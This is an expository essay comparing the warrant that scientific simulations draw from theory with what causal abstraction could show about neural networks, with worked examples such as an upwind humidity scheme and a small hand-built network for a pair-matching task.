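# Causal abstraction as a formal test of whether a neural network implements a theory-like algorithm

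## How a simulation earns trust from the theory behind it

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between a detailed description of a computation, such as the arithmetic inside a neural network, and a simpler description that a person can read, such as a short algorithm. Machine learning researchers use it to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. They change the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm can come from science, as a law of motion or a known method for solving an equation does. Scientists rely on computer simulations even when nobody can check the output, partly because the programs come from well-tested theory. A trained network does not come from theory in this way. If a test showed that it computes what the theory's equations require, would its users have the same kind of reason to rely on it?

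Since the 1990s, philosophers of science have debated what warrant simulations get from theory. Warrant here means the reasons that justify relying on a model's outputs, especially where nobody has checked them. One possible source of warrant is derivation, in which modellers obtain the simulation's program from the equations of a well-tested theory through stated steps and approximations.

### From equations to program

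The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) defines a computer simulation, in the narrowest sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. A weather model, for example, starts from differential equations for the air: Newton's second law for a moving fluid, the conservation of mass and energy, and a law that relates pressure, density and temperature. Physicists had tested these laws thoroughly before anyone used them to forecast the weather. Nobody can solve the equations for a real atmosphere by hand, so modellers approximate them with arithmetic.

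One small piece of the model is enough to see how. Suppose that a wind of constant speed u carries moisture along a line, and that nothing adds or removes any. If q stands for the grams of water vapour in each kilogram of air, then

∂q/∂t + u ∂q/∂x = 0

In words, the humidity at a fixed spot changes only because the wind brings in air from upwind. A computer cannot store q at infinitely many points. The modeller therefore cuts the line into cells of width Δx, keeps one number for each cell, and advances the clock in steps of length Δt. This is discretisation. Rates of change become differences between neighbouring cells, and the equation becomes a rule:

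q′ᵢ = qᵢ − c (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁), with c = u Δt/Δx

Here qᵢ is the present humidity in cell i, q′ᵢ is its humidity one step later, and cell i−1 is the neighbour upwind. With a wind of 10 metres per second, cells 10 kilometres wide and steps of 500 seconds, c is 0.5. If a cell holds 8 grams and its upwind neighbour holds 12, the cell's next value is 8 − 0.5 × (8 − 12), which is 10 grams. A weather model applies rules of this sort in three dimensions, to several quantities, in every cell at every step.

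The rule is not quite the equation, and the modeller can work out the difference. Expanding the rule in powers of Δx and Δt shows that, to a first approximation, it solves another equation:

∂q/∂t + u ∂q/∂x = K ∂²q/∂x², with K = (u Δx/2)(1 − c)

The extra term spreads the moisture out, as if something were mixing the air along the line. It comes from the grid, not from any physical process, but the modeller knows its size. In the example, K is 25,000 square metres per second, and halving both the cell size and the time step halves it. If c exceeds 1, meaning that the wind crosses more than one cell in a step, K turns negative and small errors grow, making the run worthless.

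Some processes are too small to resolve on any grid that a forecaster's computer can handle. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives clouds as an example. The average cloudiness over a grid box of 100 square kilometres has no clean relation to the average humidity in the box, but it does rise as humidity rises, so a modeller can insert a parameter that links the two. Climate scientists call this parameterisation, and they handle falling raindrops and radiation passing through the air in the same way. Theory may suggest the form of such a link but seldom fixes the parameter's value, so modellers tune it, adjusting it until the output fits observations.

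Engineers check a finished program in two parts. The first, verification, tests whether the program solves the equations its authors chose. This means checking both that the code carries out the intended algorithm and that the algorithm's output comes close to the true solution of the differential equations. Mathematicians have exact solutions for a few simple cases, which serve as benchmarks. For other cases, the most important technique, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to refine the grid and check whether the output converges, and how fast. For the humidity rule, the error should fall by about half when cells and steps shrink by half. If it falls more slowly, the code probably contains a mistake.

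Validation determines how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, according to a standard definition cited in *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018). A forecaster, for example, validates a rain forecast against rain gauges. Where data are scarce, modellers may have to compare parts of the simulation with separate experiments. A program can solve its equations flawlessly and still fail validation because they are the wrong equations. A program that solves its equations poorly may also fit last year's data because two errors happened to cancel.

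### What a trained network is

A neural network is also a program that does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Its input is a list, for example today's temperatures and pressures at thousands of places, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed coefficients, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, say tomorrow's temperatures. A training program, rather than a person, sets the billions of weights in a large network. It starts with random values, then many times over compares the network's output with the recorded right answers for a set of examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly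 in that direction.

A network trained this way on decades of weather records may forecast very well, although nobody wrote the conservation of mass into it. Its designers chose the number and shape of the layers, the data and the measure of error, and the training program set the rest. A modeller can explain why the humidity rule contains the factor uΔt/Δx by pointing to the equation and the steps that lead from it, but the only explanation for a weight of 0.37 is that this value, combined with all the others, lowered the error on the training examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists mostly use simulations where they can assume established principles and causal connections, and they often turn to machine learning where they do not know such connections or where none exist.

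### Both are opaque

People cannot fully follow a simulation, just as they cannot fully follow a neural network. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the ones that matter for justifying the result. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. He argued that simulations are essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for any human or group of humans to examine and justify every element. This is hard to dispute given the size of the programs. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, put the code of a general circulation model, the main type of climate model, at several million lines, and each run executes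 parts of that code repeatedly.

A model is opaque, in the sense that matters for comparing simulations with neural networks, when no person can follow or survey the steps that lead from its input to its output. Large simulations and large networks are both opaque. Durán and Formanek split the definition into two conditions. A person may lack access to the steps because the machine generates and discards them too quickly, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in the time a human has.

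Durán and Formanek provide a way to describe the remaining difference between a simulation and a neural network. Someone who understands how a half-adder works (the small circuit that adds two binary digits) may take its result as justified without tracing the currents. A derivation permits the same thing on a much larger scale. One argument about the humidity rule covers all billion times the program applies it, so the modeller need not follow each one. Each operation in a network is also easy to understand, since it is a multiplication or an addition, but we lack an argument that covers all of them and explains why these multiplications, with these weights, should produce a correct forecast.

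### What derivation contributes

Such an argument helps the users of a simulation in five ways, though each is more limited in practice than this summary suggests. They can treat evidence for the theory as evidence for the output (transfer of evidence). They have grounds to rely on the program outside the conditions in which they have tested it (reach). They can work out what would happen if things were different (what-if answers) and how far the arithmetic may depart from the equations (error control). When something goes wrong, they have fewer places to look for the cause (fault location).

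If a weather forecast follows from the laws of fluid motion and today's observations, the extensive evidence for those laws also supports the forecast, even though hardly any of it concerns the weather on that day. The philosopher Eric Winsberg uses the term "downward" for inferences like this, from accepted theory to particular phenomena. Philosophers of science had mostly studied inferences from observations to theory, and Winsberg (1999), in *Sanctioning Models*, argued that downward inference needs its own epistemology. He also argued that the results of some simulations bear no simple relation to the theories they stem from.

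*Simulated Experiments* (Winsberg, 2003) works through the example of a shock wave that hits a bubble of gas at supersonic speed. The modeller begins with the Euler equations, which describe a compressible gas without viscosity or heat conduction. At the shock front, pressure and density jump over a distance far smaller than the finest grid cell, and a plain discretisation tends to produce wild oscillations around the jump. One remedy is artificial viscosity, which treats the gas as highly viscous near the front and so spreads the jump over enough cells for the grid to represent it. This assumption contradicts the Euler equations. Winsberg concluded that simulations which need assumptions contrary to theory do not automatically enjoy the "full faith and credit" of that theory, and he later classed artificial viscosity as a fiction.

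Evidence for a theory can also support the results of a simulation based on it, but not automatically, so each result has to be checked separately. In the usual designs of artificial viscosity, mass, momentum and energy still balance across the smeared shock front, and those balances determine the shock's speed and the size of the jump. The theory therefore supports what the simulation shows about the shock's position and strength, but not what it shows about the inside of the front.

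Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation inherits trust from the theory behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barberousse and Vorms hold that the experts, methods and mathematical principles behind a simulation pass their warrant on to its results. Symons and Alvarado deny that trust in a method extends to a device built with that method. The encyclopedia illustrates their point with human calculators, whom we trust because of evidence of their own ability, not because the rules of mathematics are sound. This is a good argument against relying on theory alone, but the example also shows why theory matters. A person's record on past sums is evidence that they follow the rules, and because the rules are sound, following them gives right answers even for sums the person has never done. If either the record or the soundness of the rules were missing, the case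 for trusting the next sum would be much weaker. For a simulation, derivation and code verification together provide the evidence that it follows the rules. Whether causal abstraction could provide that evidence for a neural network is an open question.

Reach matters because people want simulations most where observations are thin. Winsberg calls this autonomy, meaning that comparison with data cannot fully justify the results. No one can check a prediction of where Mars will be on a given day in the year 2300, but astronomers have excellent reasons to believe one calculated from celestial mechanics, since nothing in their evidence suggests that gravity will work differently by then. Theory supports only part of a climate model in this way. The large-scale flow of the atmosphere follows from laws that also hold in a warmer world. But the link between humidity and cloud is tuned to the clouds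 of the recent past, and no law guarantees that the tuned number will suit a warmer atmosphere. There the modeller extrapolates a fitted curve, much as someone using a trained network does.

Some climate scientists have built neural networks into their models. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh examined several such cases in 2021. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found neural networks a promising way to approximate processes such as convection, which the physical equations in climate models represent poorly. But she doubted that scientists could use them reliably, particularly compared with models based on physical and causal principles.

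Because the equations fix how a state develops from any starting point, a modeller can easily answer what-if questions by changing the starting point, a boundary or a force and running the program again. Winsberg notes that simulations of the shock-and-bubble experiment cover a much wider range of initial conditions than the laboratory can. A program with no theory behind it will also produce an output for any input. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, for example, places two groups on a chessboard and moves every individual who has too few neighbours of the same group. The board ends up sharply divided even when each individual has only a mild preference, and a modeller can vary that preference and see the result. But Schelling postulated the rules of movement rather than deriving them from an established theory of where people choose to live. The results therefore hold for the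 chessboard, and applying them to a city takes a further argument. In an equation-based simulation, the derivation from theory is a large part of that argument, but it covers only changes to quantities that the equations govern. If a modeller forces the clouds to thin while humidity stays fixed, the tuned link between the two can't predict the result, because it records only how they have varied together and not how either affects the other.

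Control over numerical error looks like the most secure of the five, because it is mathematics. With the coefficient K above, for example, the modeller knows what the grid adds to the physics and how to make it smaller. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss relied on this when they argued that simulations raise no new problems for the theory of knowledge. They separated the purely mathematical question of whether the computer's solution comes close enough to the true one from the question of whether the equations fit the world, which arises for every model. Winsberg replied that modellers do not keep the two questions apart in practice. They often settle for equations that compromise between the best description and what a computer can handle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where they choose the equations partly to cancel errors that the grid introduces. Its example, from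 a 2007 paper by Johannes Lenhard, is the Arakawa operator.

The meteorologist Akio Arakawa devised that operator in 1966 because long runs of early atmospheric models tended to blow up. Energy piled up in the smallest eddies the grid could hold until the numbers were meaningless. The term that describes how the flow carries its own rotation along can be written in three ways, which are equal for smooth functions but differ on a grid. Arakawa averaged the three grid versions and showed that the average keeps both total kinetic energy and total squared rotation constant, which prevents the pile-up. The original equations also keep these totals constant for two-dimensional flow without friction, so one can count the scheme as a derivation, and a more careful one than its predecessors. But the real atmosphere has friction and constantly loses kinetic energy, and modellers cared about the two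 totals because runs without the constraint had failed. One can therefore also read the scheme as a fix chosen to keep the model stable. Both readings fit the facts, but the episode rules out the view that modellers start with a finished set of equations and apply a neutral procedure to solve them.

Error analysis of this type also doesn't catch mistakes people make when they write the algorithm as code. John Symons and Jack Horner point out that a typical piece of scientific software branches so often that it contains more than 100 million possible paths, too many for anyone to test them all. They argue that the usual statistical methods for estimating error rates from a sample do not apply either, because of the way such branching distributes mistakes.

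Fault location suffers most from the size of modern models. In principle, modellers can use the derivation to look for an error in the equations, the discretisation, each parameter and the code. Julian Newman, a computer scientist discussed by Durán and Formanek, argues that well-built software is not opaque, because its modular structure lets people find and correct mistakes. Lenhard and Winsberg hold nearly the opposite view of climate models. They argue that the parts of such a model interact so strongly, and modellers have adjusted them to one another for so long, that tracing an error to one assumption is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Philosophers call this holism, meaning that evidence tests the model as a whole.

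Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In the latest round of international comparison, several climate models gave values outside the range that scientists had come to accept from earlier models. *Fixing high ECS models*, a 2022 conference paper, uses this case to revisit the problem of holism and notes that it is hard to understand why these models gave such values. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, is more optimistic. He argues that scientists do succeed in diagnosing errors in climate models, and that they would do better still if they stated in advance which errors they expected and kept a shared repertoire of known ones. He suggests that their success may rest on a tacit working knowledge of how the models behave. If he is right, holism makes diagnosis difficult but not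 impossible. But tacit knowledge comes from years of handling a model, and engineers can acquire some of it with a neural network too. Derivation from theory may therefore give a smaller advantage in finding faults than the list of places to look suggests.

### Reliability without derivation

A network that learns everything from its training data has none of these five things by derivation from theory. It can have a record of getting things right, and on one influential view, trust in a simulation also rests mostly on the right kind of record. Durán and Formanek call this view computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to yield a high proportion of true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. A good cup makes it more likely that the next will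 be good if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Similarly, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can follow all its steps.

Because opacity prevents anyone from judging a simulation's reliability by inspecting its computation, Durán and Formanek name four other sources of evidence: verification and validation, agreement among differently built models (robustness analysis), the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the techniques involved, and expert knowledge. Expertise alone is weak evidence because it can be idiosyncratic, while verification and validation are stronger because they depend on mathematics.

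Their example of robustness is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an influenza epidemic. One represented the people of Italy individually, with their households and contacts; the other divided the world into regions and moved people between them along transport routes. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The regional model predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill, which Ajelli's team traced to its assumption that people within a region mix evenly. Agreement between such different designs is good evidence that the timing is not an artefact of either model, though the evidence would be stronger if the two had not shared exactly the same initial and boundary conditions.

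Goldman allows a person to rely on a process without being able to defend it. Durán and Formanek, by contrast, require researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking that a verification procedure is reliable. Those reasons depend on further methods, which need justification in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further objections. If Symons and Horner are right about software errors, even a program's success rate is hard to estimate from a sample. Alvarado argues that judging a technical device requires considering its internal workings, because users need to know how it fails as well as how often.

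Durán and Formanek think that much of their account extends to other uses of computers, given the right methods. A trained network can have a validation record and a history, and engineers can compare networks that they have built in different ways. Verification is harder to extend, because on the standard definition it compares a program with its underlying mathematical model, and a network trained on data has no such model. Engineers can check that the software multiplies correctly, but the trained network has no equations to solve rightly or wrongly. It therefore largely lacks one of the two most secure sources on the list. For simulations, that source also presupposes a derivation; Durán and Formanek write that verification and validation make sure that well-established theories are implemented correctly. They describe a basis in well-grounded science as "at best, only necessary but not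 sufficient" for reliability, which is a milder claim than the slogan that reliability needs no theory.

Reliabilists and defenders of derivation mainly disagree about how far a simulation's track record justifies trusting it in new situations. Reliabilism extends trust from one situation to similar ones, so it depends on what counts as similar. The record is a good enough guide to similarity for tomorrow's weather in a familiar climate, but not for a climate with no precedent in the data, where someone has to say which differences matter. A defender of derivation will reply that the theory is there to identify those differences. A reliabilist can answer that knowledge of similarity may come from many sources, including theory.

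Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, would object to settling the question for simulations in general. Her view, called adequacy for purpose, is that a model should be evaluated for a particular use, since it can be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has criticised Winsberg's account for paying too little attention to differences of purpose and too much to the physical sciences, where strong theories are available. Precise predictions about a single system may call for stricter standards than claims about the general behaviour of a whole class. On this view, the value of each of the five contributions of derivation depends on how the model is used. A next-day forecast can be checked every day, so its users could probably do without most of them. A projection of sea level for 2100 can't be checked in time for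 the result to be useful, so nearly all the value of derivation there comes from reach.

Parker also complains that too much validation consists of just comparing a simulation's output with observations. She borrows the idea of a severe test from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, and wants modellers to ask whether the simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis in question were false. A model tuned to the twentieth-century temperature record will match that record whether or not it represents clouds correctly, so the match is a poor test of how it represents clouds.

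## When an algorithm exactly describes what a network computes

Matching an algorithm to observations of a neural network reveals little about how the network works, but researchers can also overwrite any number inside the network during a run. Under causal abstraction, an algorithm exactly describes a network if overwriting the network's internal values always has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

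### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. The humidity rule from the weather example defines a causal model whose variables are the humidity in each cell at each step. The rule for a cell's next humidity uses its current humidity and that of its upwind neighbour. The starting humidities depend on nothing earlier, so the rule for each is a fixed value that the user chooses.

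An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually by setting the variable to a chosen value, and lets the rest of the computation run normally. Suppose that after one step a cell holds 10 grams of vapour and its upwind neighbour holds 12. With c at 0.5, the cell's next value is 11. If we overwrite the 10 with 14 before running the second step, the next value is 13. The 14 does not depend on earlier steps, and everything after it follows the normal rules, so the change from 11 to 13 is the effect of changing that one quantity.

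*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a smaller example throughout, a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. The answer is yes for two diamonds beside two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square beside a smiling face and a frowning one. The answer is no for two diamonds beside a smiling face and a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

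The obvious algorithm for the task compares the first two objects, then the last two, and then the two results. If 0 and 1 stand for the possible objects, the algorithm is a causal model with seven variables. A₁ to A₄ hold the objects. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This is the high-level algorithm, the simple causal model that someone proposes as a description of what a network computes.

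The network is a causal model too. Its variables are its activations, and the rule for each one is the arithmetic that computes it from the previous layer. This low-level description is uncontroversial, but it has too many variables for a person to learn much from it.

### The abstraction condition

The condition that links the two models is a single equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level algorithm.
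- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in force.
- Run gives the values of all of a model's variables once the computation has finished.
- τ (tau) translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm.
- ω (omega) translates interventions, so ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i.

There are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm. The first is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The second is to translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if both ways lead to the same state for every allowed intervention. Leaving the network alone counts as an intervention, so the condition also covers ordinary runs. Some network states and interventions may have no translation, but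 every state of the algorithm must be the translation of some network state.

A trained network has no equations to verify it against, but the abstraction condition defines a similar comparison with any proposed algorithm. That algorithm could be theory-like, meaning that its variables and steps are those of a scientific theory or of a known method for solving the theory's equations. If a network carried out the humidity rule, for example, some of its activations would represent the humidity upwind. For a cell that now holds 8 grams, changing those activations from the values that represent 12 grams to the values that represent 16 should raise the cell's next value from 10 to 12 grams.

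Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) introduced the condition, which they called exact transformation, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* to determine when two models can count as consistent descriptions of the same system. Their models include chance, so the equation compares probabilities. As *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) restates it, the detailed model's translated results must have the same probability distribution as the simple model's results for every allowed intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues also required ω to preserve order, which means that if one intervention fixes everything that another fixes and something more, their translations must be related in the same way.

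This definition accepts some bad matches. If the only allowed intervention is to change nothing, a model in which wet streets cause rain passes as long as it gives the right probabilities for the two occurring together. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a subtler case, in which the condition still holds after the simple model has lost a causal link. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible".

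Two of them, Beckers and Halpern, had already proposed a remedy in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). They let τ determine ω, so that nobody can pair interventions to suit the result. To find the counterpart of a low-level intervention, one takes all the low-level states that agree with it and translates them using τ. If the translations are exactly the states that agree with some high-level intervention, that high-level intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has none. In the strong version of their definition, every possible high-level intervention must also be the counterpart of some low-level intervention. They found this too demanding for some applications, and gave an example where a useful abstraction holds only after the modeller rules out one type of low-level intervention.

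Their most concrete definition is constructive abstraction, which assigns separate groups of low-level variables to separate high-level variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) adopted it for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A researcher sorts the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm. Neurons that belong to no variable form the unmapped remainder. For each variable, the researcher gives a rule that turns the activations in its group into a value of that variable. Together, these rules make up τ. They also determine ω, because fixing all the neurons in a group corresponds to setting its variable to the value the rule gives.

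Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, though in a more general framework. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Lorenz and Tull write that researchers have no unified formalism and do not agree on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter notion, in which each rule of the high-level model must correspond to a definite arrangement of low-level parts. This would suit anyone who wants a network to follow a theory's individual steps, but they leave open how often real cases meet it.

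*Causal Abstraction* by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) is the fullest treatment for neural networks. They leave out probability because the networks they study always give the same output for the same input. They also allow a wider range of interventions, which turn out to be necessary for analyzing trained networks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote out a network for the pair task with thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes

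h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore the size of the difference between the first two objects, and h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference between the last two. The second hidden layer compares these sums and also passes them on:

k₁ = ReLU((h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)), k₂ = ReLU((h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂)), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

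The output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99 k₃ − 0.99 k₄)

To match the network with the algorithm, the researcher maps each input to the corresponding A variable. The pair h₁ and h₂ maps to B₁, which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise. The pair h₃ and h₄ maps to B₂ by the same rule. The output y maps to C, which is 1 if y is zero or less. The four neurons of the second hidden layer remain unmapped.

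The table uses the input 1, 0, 1, 1, in which the first pair differs and the second matches. In the right-hand column, h₃ and h₄ are overwritten with 0 and 1, the values they would have if the third object were 0 and the fourth were 1. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets B₂ to 0.

| | Ordinary run | With h₃ and h₄ set to 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₁ to x₄ | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
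| First hidden layer, h₁ to h₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer, k₁ to k₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output y | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 |
| Network's state, translated to B₁, B₂, C | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Algorithm's own B₁, B₂, C | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last two rows agree in both columns. The intervention changes the network's answer from no to yes even though the objects are the same. The algorithm predicts this change because B₁ and B₂ are now both 0.

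The minus signs in front of 0.99 correct Geiger, Harding and Icard's text, which prints the last two weights as +0.99. Those weights would make y 1.98 in the right-hand column and the answer no, and the network would also fail on every ordinary input in which both pairs differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a formula for a larger version of the same network in which both terms are negative. (Their rule for reading the answer from the output neurons has to be reversed to fit that formula.) In the larger version, each shape is a pair of arbitrary numbers, so some shapes differ more than others. If one pair differed by 3 and the other by 1, a network that only compared the two sums would find them unequal and wrongly answer no. Subtracting 0.99 times the total of the two sums prevents this.

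The small network matches the algorithm in every case. Its output depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a pair that differs. Of the four possible combinations, the two with equal sums give y = 0 and the answer yes, while the other two give y = 0.01 and the answer no. This holds whether the sums come from the inputs or from overwriting the neurons with the values another input would give them.

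The match fails for values that no input produces. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are both set to 3. The rule translates them as a matching pair because they are equal, so if the second pair also matches, the algorithm outputs yes. But k₁ and k₃ are now 6, so y is 6 − 5.94 = 0.06 and the network outputs no. The rule for B₁ therefore has to apply only to the values that h₁ and h₂ can reach: 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition permits this because a group's rule need not cover every combination of activations. They write that constructive abstraction limits interventions to what happens in the network on its possible inputs. An exact match therefore has no exceptions within a stated range, and anyone relying on it has to know that range, just as a modeller has to know that the humidity rule fails when c exceeds 1.

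### What equal outputs and readable variables leave out

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Suppose we rewire the small network so that it compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth. With objects coded as 0 and 1, its outputs stay the same on all sixteen inputs, because both versions output yes exactly when the number of 1s is even. But the pair-equality algorithm no longer describes the network. On the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0, every neuron in the rewired hidden layers is zero. The first two objects are equal in the first input and different in the second, so no rule for reading B₁ from those neurons can be correct for both inputs.

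The difference matters when the algorithms are applied to new objects. Given a triangle, a triangle, a square and a pentagon, the original algorithm returns "no" because only the first pair matches. An algorithm that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth finds a difference both times and returns "yes". A network's outputs on the sixteen inputs could not have shown which algorithm it had learned, but an intervention on its hidden layer could have.

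Equal behaviour is a very coarse form of abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that one can represent any behaviour as a causal model that connects inputs directly to outputs, with no intermediate variables. An exact match therefore reveals more when the algorithm has more intermediate variables. They apply the point to LIME, a method that explains a network's decision by fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside. The explanation therefore contains no information about what happens between input and output, although LIME's proponents consider it an advantage that the method doesn't depend on a network's internals.

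Researchers also study networks by decoding, in which they train a small classifier to predict a variable, such as whether the first pair matches, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry information about the variable, but the network may not use that information. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit with the same inputs as the pair-equality algorithm and two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. The circuit's output is always correct, and a classifier could read B₁ from D₁ perfectly. But nothing depends on D₁, so overwriting it doesn't change the output, whereas in the algorithm, changing B₁ reverses the answer. The algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the circuit under any grouping of the circuit's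 variables.

Philosophers who study mental representation draw a similar distinction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three requirements for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Decoding tests only the first requirement. In the small network, overwriting h₃ and h₄ also tests the other two, because it makes those neurons misrepresent the second pair and the answer changes as a result.

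### Re-describing the state before grouping it

Trained networks rarely keep one variable in one set of neurons, as the hand-built network does. They tend to spread each variable over many neurons and let each neuron take part in several variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and answers yes only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons, s and t, hold a mixture of the inputs:

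s = 0.94a + 0.34b, t = −0.34a + 0.94b

(The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, rounded.) The output is yes if 1.28s + 0.60t comes to 2, which happens only when a and b are both 1. Another algorithm for the same task copies a into one variable and b into another, then checks whether both copies are 1. It fails to describe the network if s is assigned to the copy of a and t to the copy of b. Decoding would support this assignment, because s takes a different value on each of the four inputs, so a can be decoded from s without error. But suppose that a is 0 and b is 1, and someone overwrites s with 0.94, its value when a is 1 and b is 0. Both copies in the algorithm are now 1, so it outputs yes. In the network, 1.28s + 0.60t comes to about 1.77, so the answer stays no. Swapping the two neurons fails as well.

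A change of coordinates solves the problem. If u = 0.94s − 0.34t and v = 0.34s + 0.94t, then u equals a and v equals b. Setting u to 1, leaving v at 1 and converting back gives s = 1.28 and t = 0.60, and the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. The conversion loses no information, because u and v determine s and t. It is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's internal state in new coordinates and assigns some of them to the algorithm's variables.

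An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after the network's state is described in new coordinates. The researcher chooses these coordinates and then groups them instead of the neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that this step was essential for a network trained on the pair task. Researchers found no grouping of its neurons that matched the pair-equality algorithm, but rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal a match. They found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search.

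Setting a new coordinate is more complicated than setting a neuron. Changing u while keeping v fixed requires changing both s and t, and their new values depend on their old ones. The theory therefore needs interventions that modify a rule instead of replacing it with a fixed value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of setting one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 4 turns 273 into 243 and 918 into 948. The result depends on the original number, but the digit behaves like a variable that one can set independently of the other digits.

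Not every modification behaves this way, so a set of interventions must have two properties that ordinary value-setting has. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must erase the first. Setting digits meets both requirements. Swapping 0 and 1 fails the second, because a second swap restores the original value instead of having the same effect as a single swap. These requirements ensure that each new coordinate can be changed separately, but they do not limit how complicated the change of coordinates may be.

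The circuit with the idle variable D₁ shows what this freedom permits. D₁ records whether the first pair matches (B₁), and D₂ records whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. Together they determine B₂, which is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 if they are not. This re-description turns the circuit into the pair-equality algorithm, and every intervention has the predicted effect. But setting B₁ to 0 comes close to rebuilding the circuit so that it runs the algorithm, because one has to fix D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that checks whether the third and fourth objects differ.

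### "No computation without abstraction"

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the definition to say when a physical system, such as a network or a brain, carries out a computation. Their principle, "no computation without abstraction", is that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. The name plays on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". The principle belongs to a tradition, which includes the philosopher David Chalmers, in which implementing a computation means having the right causal structure.

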